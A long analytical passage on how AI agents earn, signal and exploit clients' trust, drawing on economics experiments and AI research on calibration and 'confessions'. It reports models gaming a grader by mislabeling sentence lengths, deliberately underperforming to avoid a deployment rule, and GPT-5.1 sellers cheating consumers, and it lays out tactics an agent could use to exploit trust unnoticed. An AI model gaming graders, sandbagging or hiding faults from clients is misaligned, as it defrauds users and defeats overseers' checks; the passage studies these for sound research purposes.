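Bigoni and colleagues found that, with human trustors, the strategic motive raised the rate of return by 26 percentage points. Trust rose too, from 53 to 81 percent. The difference in trustworthiness is only weakly significant (p = 0.083) because people who play together influence one another, so the test could use only four independent groups for each version.

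Bigoni and colleagues attribute 26 of the 62 points to strategic motives, 24 to reciprocity and 12 to a concern for equality. The split depends on the order in which they add the motives. If they started from the sessions with random draws, strategic motives would account for 38 points and reciprocity for only 12. They prefer their own order because a trustee who would have returned out of reciprocity may already have a strategic reason to do so.

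These strategic motives had nothing to do with reputation, because play was anonymous and trustees responded to what they expected the other trustee to do in the same round. The experiment therefore shows that self-interest can make people more trustworthy, but it doesn't test the theories of Klein and Leffler or Shapiro. The two choices also had nearly equal payoffs. With 62 percent of trustees returning, retaining would have earned 30.6 tokens on average, compared with a certain 30 for returning.

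The baseline sessions support a common reply to the economic theories: many trustees honour trust without any such incentive. More than a third returned money, even though doing so cost them about 11.5 tokens on average. This made trust just worthwhile, since trustors who sent their money earned about 21 tokens instead of 20. Bacharach and colleagues' finding of trust responsiveness in Oxford, also without reputations, supports the same reply.

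The payoff model can include such motives. If an agent would give up h per task to avoid letting a client down, it delivers whenever c is at most h, even at d = 0. The Bologna trustees' choices show that h is well above zero for many people when the sums are small. The migration agent's h depends on how its owner has configured it, which a client can't learn from experiments with students.

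## How a trusted agent closes the gap

An agent that wants its clients to have an accurate view of it can do what they expect or tell them that it can't do the job. *Relativistic conceptions of trustworthiness* (Smart, Hall and Boniface, 2022) treats these as two ways of removing the same error, the difference between what the client expects and what the agent does.

Smart and colleagues base their argument on promises. A good promisor keeps its promises and avoids making ones it cannot keep. Someone who promises to repay a loan they can't afford has made a bad promise, even if they later win the lottery and repay it. Similarly, an agent that agrees to migrate a database it expects to ruin has acted badly, even if the migration works. Robbins would trust his wife to edit a paper but not to fly a plane. Smart and colleagues reply that she would refuse to fly it, so her lack of skill doesn't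 make her untrustworthy.

On this account, an agent with an R of 0.50 can be perfectly trustworthy if it makes sure everyone knows its R. Awkwardly, an agent that refused every job would also count as trustworthy, because it would never disappoint anybody. Clients want accurate expectations, but they also want the work done, so an over-trusted agent should try to improve before it turns jobs away.

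### Correcting self-assessment

The migration agent's clients over-trust it, but its own estimates would lead it to advertise. It therefore has to correct S first. The reliable way to do this is an independent check of a few hundred migrations of each kind. It should also survey its clients, because M is wrong too.

Asking the agent to reflect is much easier, but it works badly, at least for language models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' behaviour with their own predictions of it from an abstract description of the situation. Direct self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour and understated harmful behaviour. Asking the models about AI assistants in general removed most of the understatement. Much of what the models got right seemed to be about assistants in general, which fits Moran and Whiting's finding about ability. An agent therefore needs an outside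 record to check its view of its own willingness at least as much as to check its view of its ability.

Even a biased S can be useful if the bias is stable. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of prompting agents for their confidence. All three overestimated the success rate, but their estimates still helped to rank attempts. If the jobs that an agent rates at 0.85 succeed 70 percent of the time, a client can read "0.85" as 0.70, though this correction stops working when the jobs change.

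### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning can make S worse. If training rewards a language model with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a guess costs nothing, and neither does false confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

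reward = C − (q − C)²,

where C is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore gains by being honest about its chances and also by improving them.

The Brier penalty alone would not do this, because a model could earn a perfect score by answering wrongly on purpose and reporting zero confidence. Under the combined reward, deliberate failure earns 0, while an honest attempt with an even chance of success earns 0.25. With the logarithmic score, another rule that rewards honest probabilities, in place of the Brier penalty, the same attempt would earn about −0.19, so the model would do better to fail on purpose.

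Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, once on questions that require combining facts from several passages (HotpotQA) and once on mathematics. They then tested each version on familiar and unfamiliar types of questions.

| Training and test questions | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, combined reward | Calibration error, ordinary reward | Calibration error, combined reward |
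|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, familiar | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA, unfamiliar | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics, familiar | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics, unfamiliar | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, calibration improved with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar ones, the calibration error fell by about half but was still as large as the over-trust in the migration example. Telling the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty, without changing the reward, reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

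Correcting S can also lower R. In the mathematics experiment, a version of the model that was first trained on examples of written uncertainty analysis had the best calibration on unfamiliar questions, but it answered only 43.8 percent of them correctly, compared with 47.8 percent for the untrained model. The researchers suspect that the extra training made it lose other skills.

Later work found that calibration training can leave a model with very few distinct levels of confidence. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), stated confidence on programming problems clustered around a few values shared by right and wrong answers, even after training with the method of Damani and colleagues. Such figures give a client little help in deciding which programs to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the problem to the model's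 output patterns before reinforcement learning. A model that nearly always outputs one of a few values rarely produces the others, so it cannot learn from the reward when to use them. Training the model to use a wider range of confidence levels beforehand improved both calibration and discrimination across 16 benchmarks.

### Raising reliability

Once S is accurate, the agent can see where its work falls short. It succeeds with 90 percent of small databases and 50 percent of large ones, so it would gain most from practising on the large ones. Raising its success rate on large databases to 70 percent would raise its R from 0.70 to 0.80 on an equal mix of small and large ones. Practice takes time, though, and early failures can damage someone's data unless the agent practises on copies.

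Better work may also raise clients' trust. If clients learn only from the 30 percent of failures they notice, raising R from 0.70 to 0.80 raises T from 0.91 to 0.94, which narrows the gap from 0.21 to 0.14. As long as some failures stay hidden, better work alone can't close the gap unless the agent stops failing entirely.

The agent can close the gap faster by getting help. If it passes large databases to a specialist that succeeds with 90 percent of them, it achieves the success rate that clients expect. It has to pay the specialist, and some clients may not want another party to see their records. It also has to recognise which databases need the specialist before it damages them.

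Self-checking can be cheaper than either. Suppose a check detects a share q of the agent's failures and the agent repairs two-thirds of those. Then

R = 0.70 + 0.30 × q × 2/3.

Comparing every record finds all the failures and raises R to 0.90, while a quicker check that finds half of them raises it to 0.80. If the quick check also raises a false alarm on a tenth of the good migrations, and the agent redoes these with the same two-thirds chance of success, R rises only to about 0.78. An agent often repeats its mistakes when it checks its own work. If it misreads a date format during the migration, it will probably misread it again during the check and report that everything matches.

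### Choosing jobs, stating limits and declining

An agent that cannot improve its work on large databases can stop accepting those jobs. Its R on the jobs it does is then 0.90, but it loses half its business. It also has to identify the large databases before it starts work. If clients' descriptions are vague and the agent classifies only 80 percent of databases correctly, a fifth of the jobs it accepts will be large, and R will be 0.82.

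AI agents can learn to filter jobs, but the results so far are modest. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* reports that its training improved discrimination between successful and failed attempts by 0.05 to 0.10 during the first three steps of a task, compared with 0.02 for training that only taught the agent the right format. In a separate test on recorded attempts, the 10% of steps where the agent was most confident were about 4.3 times as likely as the average step to come from a successful attempt. But in two of the three environments, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the output ranked the steps better than the agent's confidence, so some of the apparent foresight may reflect how far an attempt had gone.

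If the agent still accepts large databases, it should tell clients how often it fails, though it may lose work or have to lower its price as a result. The warning also has to be specific to the size of the database. If the agent tells every client that it fails at 30 percent of jobs, the statement is true on average, but clients will over-trust it by 0.20 on large databases and under-trust it by 0.20 on small ones. Clients may also mistake an accurate warning for modesty. Smart and colleagues argue that a trustee is not at fault if the trustor persists after a clear warning. Even if that settles blame, the client's expectation is still wrong.

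Declining a job is the clearest warning, because the client can't ignore it. But the agent loses the fee, and the client loses the agent's help. If the only alternative succeeds with 40 percent of large databases, an informed client might prefer this agent, which succeeds with 50 percent. Refusing before the job starts lets the client look elsewhere, while refusing halfway through may leave it with two incomplete databases.

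Smart and colleagues point out that declining well takes some intelligence. The agent has to notice that someone is relying on it, judge whether it can do the job, compare the job with its existing commitments, and explain a refusal. Their example is a national identification system that promises privacy to citizens and obedience to government officials. When an official asks for private data, the system has to break one of the promises. More skill would not have helped, because the mistake was making both promises.

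### When silence counts as bad news

Saying nothing may not spare an agent these costs, as the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained in 1981. Suppose there are three equally common types of agent, with an R of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Each can prove its figure at no cost but cannot fake a better one, and clients pay 10 × T for a job.

If all three stay silent, clients put T at 0.7 and pay 7. The best agent can earn 9 by proving its R, so it does. Clients then know that a silent agent has an R of 0.5 or 0.7, and they pay 6. The middle agent can now earn 7 by proving its R, so it does the same. Only the worst agent is still silent, so clients know that a silent agent has an R of 0.5, and they pay 5. The worst agent gains nothing from staying silent, so it may as well disclose.

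This unravelling depends on several assumptions. The table shows what happens when one of them fails.

| What changes | Who discloses | T for silent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All three | 0.50 (if any were silent) |
| Proof costs 1.5 | Only the 0.9 agent | 0.60 |
| Half of each type have no proof | The 0.7 and 0.9 agents that have proof | 0.65 |
| Clients infer nothing from silence | At least the 0.9 agent | 0.70 |

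When proof costs 1.5, the middle agent would earn 5.5 after paying for it, so it stays silent and earns 6. When half the agents have no proof, clients can't tell a silent 0.5 agent with a bad test result from agents that never took the test. They over-trust that agent by 0.15 and under-trust the untested 0.9 agents by 0.25. In the last case the middle agent earns 7 whether or not it discloses.

Two further assumptions matter for AI agents. The first is that clients can verify the claims, because otherwise every agent would claim 0.9 and the claim would mean nothing. The second is that agents know their own R. An overconfident agent will volunteer a wrong figure, with no reason to think it is hiding anything.

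### Admitting failures afterwards

Besides disclosing the failures it expects before a job, an agent can report the ones that happen, which in effect raises the detection rate v. Suppose clients notice 30 percent of the migration agent's failures on their own and the agent reports 80 percent of the rest. Clients then learn of 86 percent of all failures, and T settles at 0.74 instead of 0.91. With R at 0.70, the gap falls from 0.21 to 0.04 without any change in the work.

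OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report when they haven't followed instructions. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, called a "confession", that lists the instructions it should have followed and assesses whether it did. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on the main answer therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it.

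In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and labeled them "(12)" or "(18)", which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement. When researchers trained a model against such a grader, it learned to trick the grader in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

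*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the two results can differ. Suppose an honest solution to a hard programming task passes the tests 10 percent of the time and a trick passes 50 percent of the time, so the trick earns more reward on average. A lie in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but a model that cheated can easily show how it cheated. If the grader accepts this evidence more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a lie.

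OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess was 4.4 percent. Read literally, this is a share of all responses, so the share of breaches that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke an instruction. If it did so in a fifth of its responses, it failed to confess to 22 percent of those breaches.

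Most of the missed cases came from confusion, either because the instructions were unclear or because the model hadn't realised that it had made a mistake. Confessions are therefore less likely to reveal exploitation when the agent is unaware of it, for example because it wrongly believes that its migration succeeded.

The method may also be weaker at revealing motives. Barak and colleagues found that training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour in most tests, but results seemed to get worse in a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the missed cases, the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not clearly say it did so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. A client reading such a confession would think the agent less able, when the problem was its willingness. A confession also covers only what somebody thought to ask about. Comparisons between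 confessions and monitoring a model's written reasoning gave mixed results.

An agent benefits from honesty in this training because confessing does not affect the main reward. But a client who reads a working agent's confession may pay less or leave. In the earlier payoff model, an agent that admits every lapse raises its exposure probability to 1. Its owner can prevent this exposure by keeping the confessions private, but then clients' trust does not change. OpenAI presents the work as a proof of concept whose main use is monitoring and diagnosis, and notes that confessions do not prevent bad behaviour.

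Honesty learned on simple questions may carry over to more serious matters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that had learned to admit factual mistakes on such questions also admitted to hidden objectives. It also raises the concern that honesty training could make a model worse at its ordinary work, since both use the same parameters. Its own method stores the honest behaviour in an add-on that is switched off while the model does that work.

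Models can also confess to things that aren't true. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct was asked 40 questions about each of four traits it hadn't been trained to have, and it admitted to each trait in 7 or 8 of them. Two Qwen models never did so in more than 1 of 40. Suppose a tenth of an agent's jobs contain a hidden fault and the agent confesses to 90 percent of those faults. If it also falsely confesses to a fault in 20 percent of its good jobs, only a third of its confessions are true. If it does so in 2.5 percent of its good jobs, 80 percent of its confessions are true.

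### Costly signals

Suppose an under-trusted agent has an R of 0.90, but clients put T at 0.70. It can't convince them just by stating its R, because an agent with an R of 0.50 would make the same claim. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that an act can distinguish the two if it is easier for a skilled agent than for an unskilled one.

Suppose being trusted is worth 6, and a certificate costs a skilled agent 2 and an unskilled one 8. The skilled agent gains 4 by getting it, while the unskilled agent would lose 2, so it doesn't try. Clients who trust only certified agents are therefore always right. The certificate distinguishes the two agents even if studying for it teaches them nothing, as in Spence's example of education that doesn't change a worker's productivity.

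The certificate distinguishes skilled from unskilled agents only while being trusted is worth between 2 and 8. If the value rises to 10, unskilled agents gain 2 by getting certified as well. They also gain at a value of 6 if better software cuts their cost to 5. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) raises similar concerns about the signals that AI companies send. A bare statement of ethical commitment takes almost no effort, so it cannot show good intentions unless it reliably goes with good behaviour. An expensive signal may be too much for a company that has to compete, and once people know which signal is rewarded, they have a reason to send it even if they lack the quality it is meant to show.

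Signalling can even leave skilled agents worse off. Suppose that without certificates, clients would pay every agent 6 times the share of agents that are skilled. If 80 percent are skilled, each agent would earn 4.8, but a certified agent keeps only 4. Skilled agents gain from certificates only if they make up less than two-thirds of the market. But no skilled agent can gain by opting out alone, because clients would assume it was unskilled.

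A demonstration is a more direct signal because skill itself makes it easier to pass. If half of all agents have an R of 0.90 and half have an R of 0.50, an agent's T should rise from 0.70 to 0.88 after it completes five typical jobs in a row, because good agents do this 59 percent of the time and poor ones 3 percent. Migrating five databases that any agent could migrate would not raise T.

Gifts affect the other component of R, willingness. The theory of relational capital treats an unrequested gift as evidence of willingness because it suggests that the giver won't cheat. The migration agent might offer a new client a free backup, for example. The gift is convincing only if it costs more than a dishonest agent could expect to gain by cheating before its clients found out. It doesn't address a client's doubts about the agent's ability.

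Signals can also backfire. A client that sees the gift as a bribe may trust the agent less. A top agent that displays a basic certificate may seem unable to get a better one. And an agent that moves into a new market to show what it can do may lose the trust of existing partners, who feel abandoned.

### Certifiers and the robo-advisor experiment

A certificate also requires the client to trust the certifier. If the client believes there is a 50 percent chance that the certifier tests agents properly, a certificate that should raise T from 0.70 to 0.90 raises it to 0.80. Agents will therefore pay more for a certificate from a widely trusted certifier.

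Mathematical proof might seem to reduce the need for trust. In formal verification, a computer proves that a system has some property for every possible input, while ordinary testing covers only a sample. For example, a proof could guarantee that a robo-advisor (an automated financial adviser) never recommends a risky portfolio to a risk-averse customer. *Formal verification for roboadvisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a proof affects ordinary users. The study asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an adviser should invest. Each person saw one of four advisers.

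| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

People reported slightly less trust in the verified AI than in the one with no assurance, yet they invested more with it. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the mismatch between stated trust and behaviour may be due to chance. For the sums invested, the p-value was 0.54, or 0.42 with a rank-based test, which suits such uneven data better. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals may influence behaviour without people noticing. Across all participants, people who trusted their adviser more also invested more (a correlation of 0.46).

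The lack of an effect doesn't show that users ignore proof in general. Participants invested imaginary money and received only a brief explanation of verification. The researchers also told them that certification did not guarantee correct functioning and that verification did not guarantee appropriate working processes. Even a user who fully understood the proof had limited reason to invest more, because it covered how the system used customers' preferences and goals and could not guarantee good returns.

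Verification made people feel they understood the adviser better, with an average rating of 3.30 out of 5, compared with 2.95 for the AI with no assurance. That feeling can also mislead them, because people can feel informed without having an accurate T.

News of results had a far larger effect. Participants later learned that the adviser had either gained 10 percent a year or lost 3 percent a year over five years. Those who heard about a gain rated its dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 for those who heard about a loss, although they were also told that the market was partly responsible. An under-trusted agent may therefore gain more from a few visible successes than from a proof that its clients can't interpret. But if those successes came from a rising market, the agent may soon be over-trusted.

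## How a trusted agent exploits skills that others cannot check

An over-trusted agent that prefers to keep the gap has to stop its clients from discovering it. In the payoff model, exploiting trust has the highest payoff when the exposure probability d is low. An agent can lower d by choosing carefully which jobs it takes, where it saves effort and when it cheats.

### Five forms and the traces they leave

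The table lists the main forms, using the migration agent as the example.

| What the agent does | Example | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Takes tasks beyond its skill | Accepts large databases on a reputation earned with small ones | Success falls sharply as jobs get harder |
| Saves effort where nobody looks | Checks recent records and skips old ones | Random audits find most faults in records that clients rarely open |
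| Earns a name on cheap jobs and spends it on costly ones | Migrates small databases well and neglects a few valuable ones | Success weighted by value is far below success by count |
| Cheats before leaving | Stops all checks in its last month | Complaints bunch at the end of its record |
| Claims skills that nobody tests | Advertises database repair, which no client has ordered yet | Claims have no results behind them |

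Every trace also has an innocent explanation. An agent may take jobs that are too hard for it because it is overconfident, or receive complaints and then close down because its equipment is failing.

An agent can raise trust while lowering quality by saving effort where clients rarely notice faults. Suppose that without checks, 30 of 100 migrations would go wrong, 9 in recent records and 21 in old ones. Clients notice 90 percent of the faults in recent records and 10 percent of those in old ones. The agent has time to check only one kind of record, and it can repair two-thirds of the faults in the kind it checks.

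| Records the agent checks | R | T after many jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Old | 0.84 | 0.91 |

An agent that wants to be trusted will check the recent records, even though its clients would be better off if it checked the old ones.

The third form works because many rating systems count every job equally. If the agent completes 95 small jobs worth 1 each and cheats on five large ones worth 100 each, the Beta formula gives it a score of 0.94, even though it has delivered only 16 percent of the value clients entrusted to it.

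In 2009, computer scientists Reid Kerr and Robin Cohen showed that simulated sellers could defeat published trust and reputation systems just by planning when to sell honestly and when to cheat. Designers had often tested these systems only against agents that cheat at random.

Some cheaters exploit the delay before bad news reaches other clients. In the payoff model, suppose that the agent's price falls only k tasks after a client exposes it. The loss then arrives k tasks later, so the highest cost c at which delivering pays shrinks by a factor of δ^k:

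c ≤ δ^k × δd(p_H − p_L)/(1 − δ + δd).

With δ = 0.95 and d = 0.09, the limit falls from 3.8 with no delay to 1.4 with a delay of 20 tasks. If comparing records costs an agent 3 per task, a delay of five tasks is enough to make skipping the comparison worthwhile. The incentive to skip it is stronger if the agent can take on extra jobs during the delay, which would produce a burst of new business just before its rating drops.

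Other attacks target the ratings. An agent can create fake clients to praise it or slander its competitors, and it can escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Fake praise has a large effect when the real record is short. An agent with 14 successes and 6 failures has a Beta mean of 0.68, and 48 fake successes raise it to 0.90. The sign of fake praise is a group of raters who have rated hardly anyone else.

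### Sellers who are about to leave

The payoff model predicts that an agent will cheat more when it is about to leave. In a 2010 study, the economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu looked for this pattern in eBay sellers' histories. Sellers received more negative feedback just before they left than over their careers as a whole, and sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave.

This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. A seller might neglect buyers because he has decided to leave, or he might leave because unhappy buyers have ruined his business. A seller who falls ill would produce the same record without intending anything.

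Cabral and Hortaçsu also found that a seller's weekly sales growth fell from 5 percent to -8 percent after the first negative rating, and that the next negative ratings arrived about 25 percent faster than the first. One explanation is that sellers work hard to keep a spotless record and make less effort once they lose it. Buyers may also complain more readily about a seller someone else has already criticised.

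### Credence goods and their three abuses

An eBay buyer at least sees what arrives, but clients of some services can't judge the work even afterwards. A car owner can tell whether the car runs after a repair but not whether it needed all the new parts. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called such services credence goods in 1973. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) contrasts them with experience goods such as wine, whose quality buyers learn by consuming them.

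The seller of a credence good both diagnoses the problem and sells the solution, which allows three abuses. Overtreatment means doing more than the client needs, such as replacing parts that still work. Undertreatment means doing too little to solve the problem. Overcharging means billing for work the seller didn't do.

Suppose some databases need only a copy, while others need their format converted. The migration agent overtreats if it converts a database it could have copied, undertreats if it copies one that needed conversion, and overcharges if it makes a copy and bills for a conversion.

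Undertreatment can show up in the client's own record, because some of the data won't work. The other two abuses leave a working database, so the client counts a success. An agent could therefore have an R of 0.90 and a T of 0.90 while overcharging every client. A gap appears only if the client defines the task to include an honest diagnosis and an honest bill as well as a working migration.

An agent's prices affect which abuses tempt it. If a copy costs the agent 2 and a conversion costs it 6, it earns 1 on either service at prices of 3 and 7, so it has no financial reason to recommend the wrong one. At prices of 6 and 8, it earns 4 on a copy but only 2 on a conversion, so a client who can verify which service the agent performed, but not which one was necessary, should be wary of an agent that charges these prices.

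### Credence goods in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues tested these ideas with 936 students, in groups of four sellers and four consumers who played 16 rounds. Each consumer had an even chance of needing the cheap or the expensive treatment and didn't know which. A sufficient treatment was worth 10 to the consumer, and the two treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, as in the example above. Sellers posted their prices first. Consumers who stayed out and sellers without customers each earned 1.6.

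The experimenters switched four conditions on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. Under liability, sellers had to solve the consumer's problem. Under verifiability, they had to charge for the treatment they actually provided. Under reputation, consumers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, though they never learned how those sellers had treated others. Under competition, consumers could choose among the four sellers instead of being assigned one at random.

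In theory, the market should collapse if none of these conditions holds. A selfish seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the high price. The consumer gets 10 only half the time, so trading is worth 5 minus the price, which is more than the 1.6 from not trading only if the price is 3 or less. But at a price of 3 the seller earns 1, which is less than she gets by staying out. Either liability or verifiability should be enough to restore full efficiency.

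The table shows what happened without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players realised.

| | Neither rule | Liability | Verifiability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers who traded | 45% | 82% | 50% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 84% | 16% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | ruled out | 60% | ruled out |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 2% | 5% | 3% |
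| Overcharging | 88% | 75% | ruled out | ruled out |

Liability worked about as well as predicted, and verifiability achieved almost nothing. With verifiability, sellers were supposed to set prices that gave them the same profit margin on both treatments, which would have shown consumers that sellers had no reason to cheat. Sellers did so in only about 4 percent of cases. The most common prices were 6 and 8, probably because they look fair. These prices split the gains evenly when the seller treats the consumer honestly, but the seller also earns twice as much profit from the cheap treatment as from the expensive one.

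With neither rule in force, more than a quarter of sellers always provided the cheap treatment and charged the high price. Another 27 percent provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, although some may have overcharged for it. Consumers learned slowly. After a sufficient treatment, 57 percent traded in the next round, compared with 32 percent after undertreatment. In the versions without liability, consumers earned about 1.0 per round, less than they would have earned by staying out.

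With neither rule in force, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 percent, but undertreatment stayed at about the same level (56 percent). This is surprising, because undertreatment is the one abuse that a consumer can recognise with certainty. Competition lowered the average price paid from 7.1 to 5.4 and raised trade to 73 percent. But sellers undertreated 73 percent of the consumers who needed the expensive treatment, so more than a third of the treatments consumers bought didn't work, and efficiency was no higher than before.

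These sellers needed no skill, because the computer told them which treatment each consumer needed, so their failures came from unwillingness. Real experts can also misdiagnose, which makes exploitation harder to identify outside the laboratory.

### Taxi rides in Athens

A taxi ride in an unfamiliar city is a credence good in which honest mistakes play little part, because most drivers know the way. An observer with a map can also measure any detour. *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues, 2013) used such rides to test whether drivers cheat passengers who seem unable to notice.

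In *Don't get taken for a ride* (Balafoutas 2013), five undercover experimenters took 348 taxi rides on 16 routes in Athens. They worked in groups of three and rotated through three roles. A "local" named the destination in Greek. A "non-local" also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city. A "foreigner" said the same thing as the non-local in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare system either. In the first half of the project, described in a 2011 draft by Balafoutas and colleagues, the three passengers each carried a hidden GPS logger and took separate taxis from the same rank within a minute or two of one another.

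Drivers took non-locals and foreigners on detours about twice as long as the ones they took with locals. They used false surcharges or manipulated meters to overcharge about one in five foreigners, but only about one in 20 other passengers. Drivers therefore matched the fraud to what the passenger seemed not to know, adding distance for those who didn't know the route and also charging wrong fares to those who didn't know the tariff either.

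Since the roles rotated, the differences between them are good evidence that drivers deliberately exploited what they took to be passengers' ignorance. A driver might honestly choose a longer route to avoid a traffic jam, but neither traffic nor the driver's knowledge of the city depends on what the passenger says on getting in.

The cheating was modest in scale. Across the draft's 174 rides, the average trip included 1 unnecessary kilometre out of 12.9, and Balafoutas writes that most drivers were honest. The draft also reported more cheating of passengers who wore suits and carried briefcases, but the published study found no effect of perceived income. Clients can probably learn little from small differences in who gets cheated.

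Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi compared taxis with Uber cars on matched trips, which shared the same best route. Taxi drivers made detours of about 7 percent on airport routes, and again the detours were longer for non-local passengers. Uber drivers were more likely to take detours to or from the airport when surge pricing was high, so they responded to incentives too. (Dowlatabadi worked for Uber.)

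### Needless fillings in Switzerland

Incompetence is harder to rule out in medicine. Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one test patient to Swiss dentists and found that 28 percent recommended treatment he didn't need.

In the 2017 draft by Gottschalk and colleagues, a patient visited 180 randomly selected dentists with the same X-ray. He had a patch of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Under the Swiss guidelines it should not be filled, and four reference dentists agreed. Fifty of the 180 nevertheless recommended fillings, at an average cost of 535 francs.

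The 50 dentists each proposed between one and six fillings, and together they named at least 13 different teeth. If all of them had recognised the harmless patch and simply wanted to earn money from it, most should have picked the same tooth. The spread suggests that some dentists misread the X-ray, or that some looked for any tooth they could plausibly treat.

Other results point to incentives. For each extra day that a patient had to wait for the next appointment, the chance of a needless recommendation fell by more than one percentage point. But dentists with shorter waits may have had fewer patients because they were worse dentists, so this isn't clear evidence of exploitation either. The number of dentists in the area made no significant difference.

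The patient's apparent knowledge mattered less than the passenger's did in the taxi experiment. On some visits the patient said he had sent his X-ray to an internet platform and was waiting for its diagnosis, but this didn't significantly change how often dentists recommended needless treatment. Dentists may expect patients to believe them over a website, whereas a taxi driver can't easily justify a detour to a passenger who knows the route. The experimenters couldn't study undertreatment this way because it would have meant denying a patient necessary care.

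### Language models as sellers and buyers

Software agents that sell expert services face the same incentives. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, repeated the competitive versions of the laboratory market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in every role, keeping the same costs, prices and groups of four sellers and four consumers. They gave some sellers no objective and told others to care only about their own payoff, about fairness towards the consumer, or about the total payoff of both sides.

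The table shows undertreatment over 16 rounds with neither liability nor verifiability. The human figures come from Dulleck and colleagues.

| Sellers | Consumers can't identify sellers | Consumers can identify sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% |

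One sentence in the instructions took the same model from cheating in nearly every case to cheating in almost none. Its competence stayed the same, so only its willingness to cheat had changed. Testing the model's knowledge would not show a client which sentence its owner had given it.

The 100 percent figure for sellers without an objective may reflect the prompt, which told the model to play a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, and stated that sellers had no legal obligation to solve the consumer's problem. A model might reasonably take this as an invitation to play selfishly, and the same model could treat real customers differently. Erlei and Meub tested no other model.

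The consumer agents were easy to exploit because they looked at price levels and ignored the incentives behind them. In single-round markets with verifiability, every consumer chose sellers without an objective, who charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one. These sellers earned 2 on the cheap treatment and 1 on the expensive one, so consumers should have expected undertreatment. Consumers avoided the self-interested sellers, who charged about 5 and 9 and would have earned 3 on either treatment, which by the standard theory made them the ones to trust. But these sellers also intended to cheat, although it would have gained them nothing.

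Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most consumers entered the market, but they rarely punished fraud. They also crowded around the same sellers, so an active seller served about three consumers per round on average, compared with 1.5 in the human markets. One dishonest agent can therefore do more damage when the buyers are also agents.

The effect of reputation is hard to judge from this study. Erlei and Meub report that making sellers identifiable raised total income when the sellers had no objective and lowered it when they were self-interested. But some of these incomes don't fit the rates of fraud. If sellers undertreat every consumer with a big problem, a market's expected income is at most 12 per round, yet markets with self-interested sellers averaged about 15 without reputation. Fewer than the intended half of the simulated consumers may have had big problems, so the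 fraud rates are safer evidence than the incomes.

Liability helped the software agents as it had helped the students, and in single-round markets all the consumers took part. But *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) found that under liability, even sellers told to maximise the total payoff overcharged whenever they could. Overcharging moves money from consumers to sellers and leaves the total unchanged, so the instruction gave them no reason to avoid it. Only the sellers with a fairness objective were honest. An owner who wants an honest agent therefore has to choose an objective that rules out all three abuses.

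### Claims that win the job

Clients often hire an agent based on a description it wrote itself. Suppose an agent lists 20 skills but has only 12 of them. A client who tests three at random has an 81 percent chance of finding at least one false claim. But if every client tests the same three popular skills, the agent needs only those three to pass, and the other claims can stay on the list untested for years.

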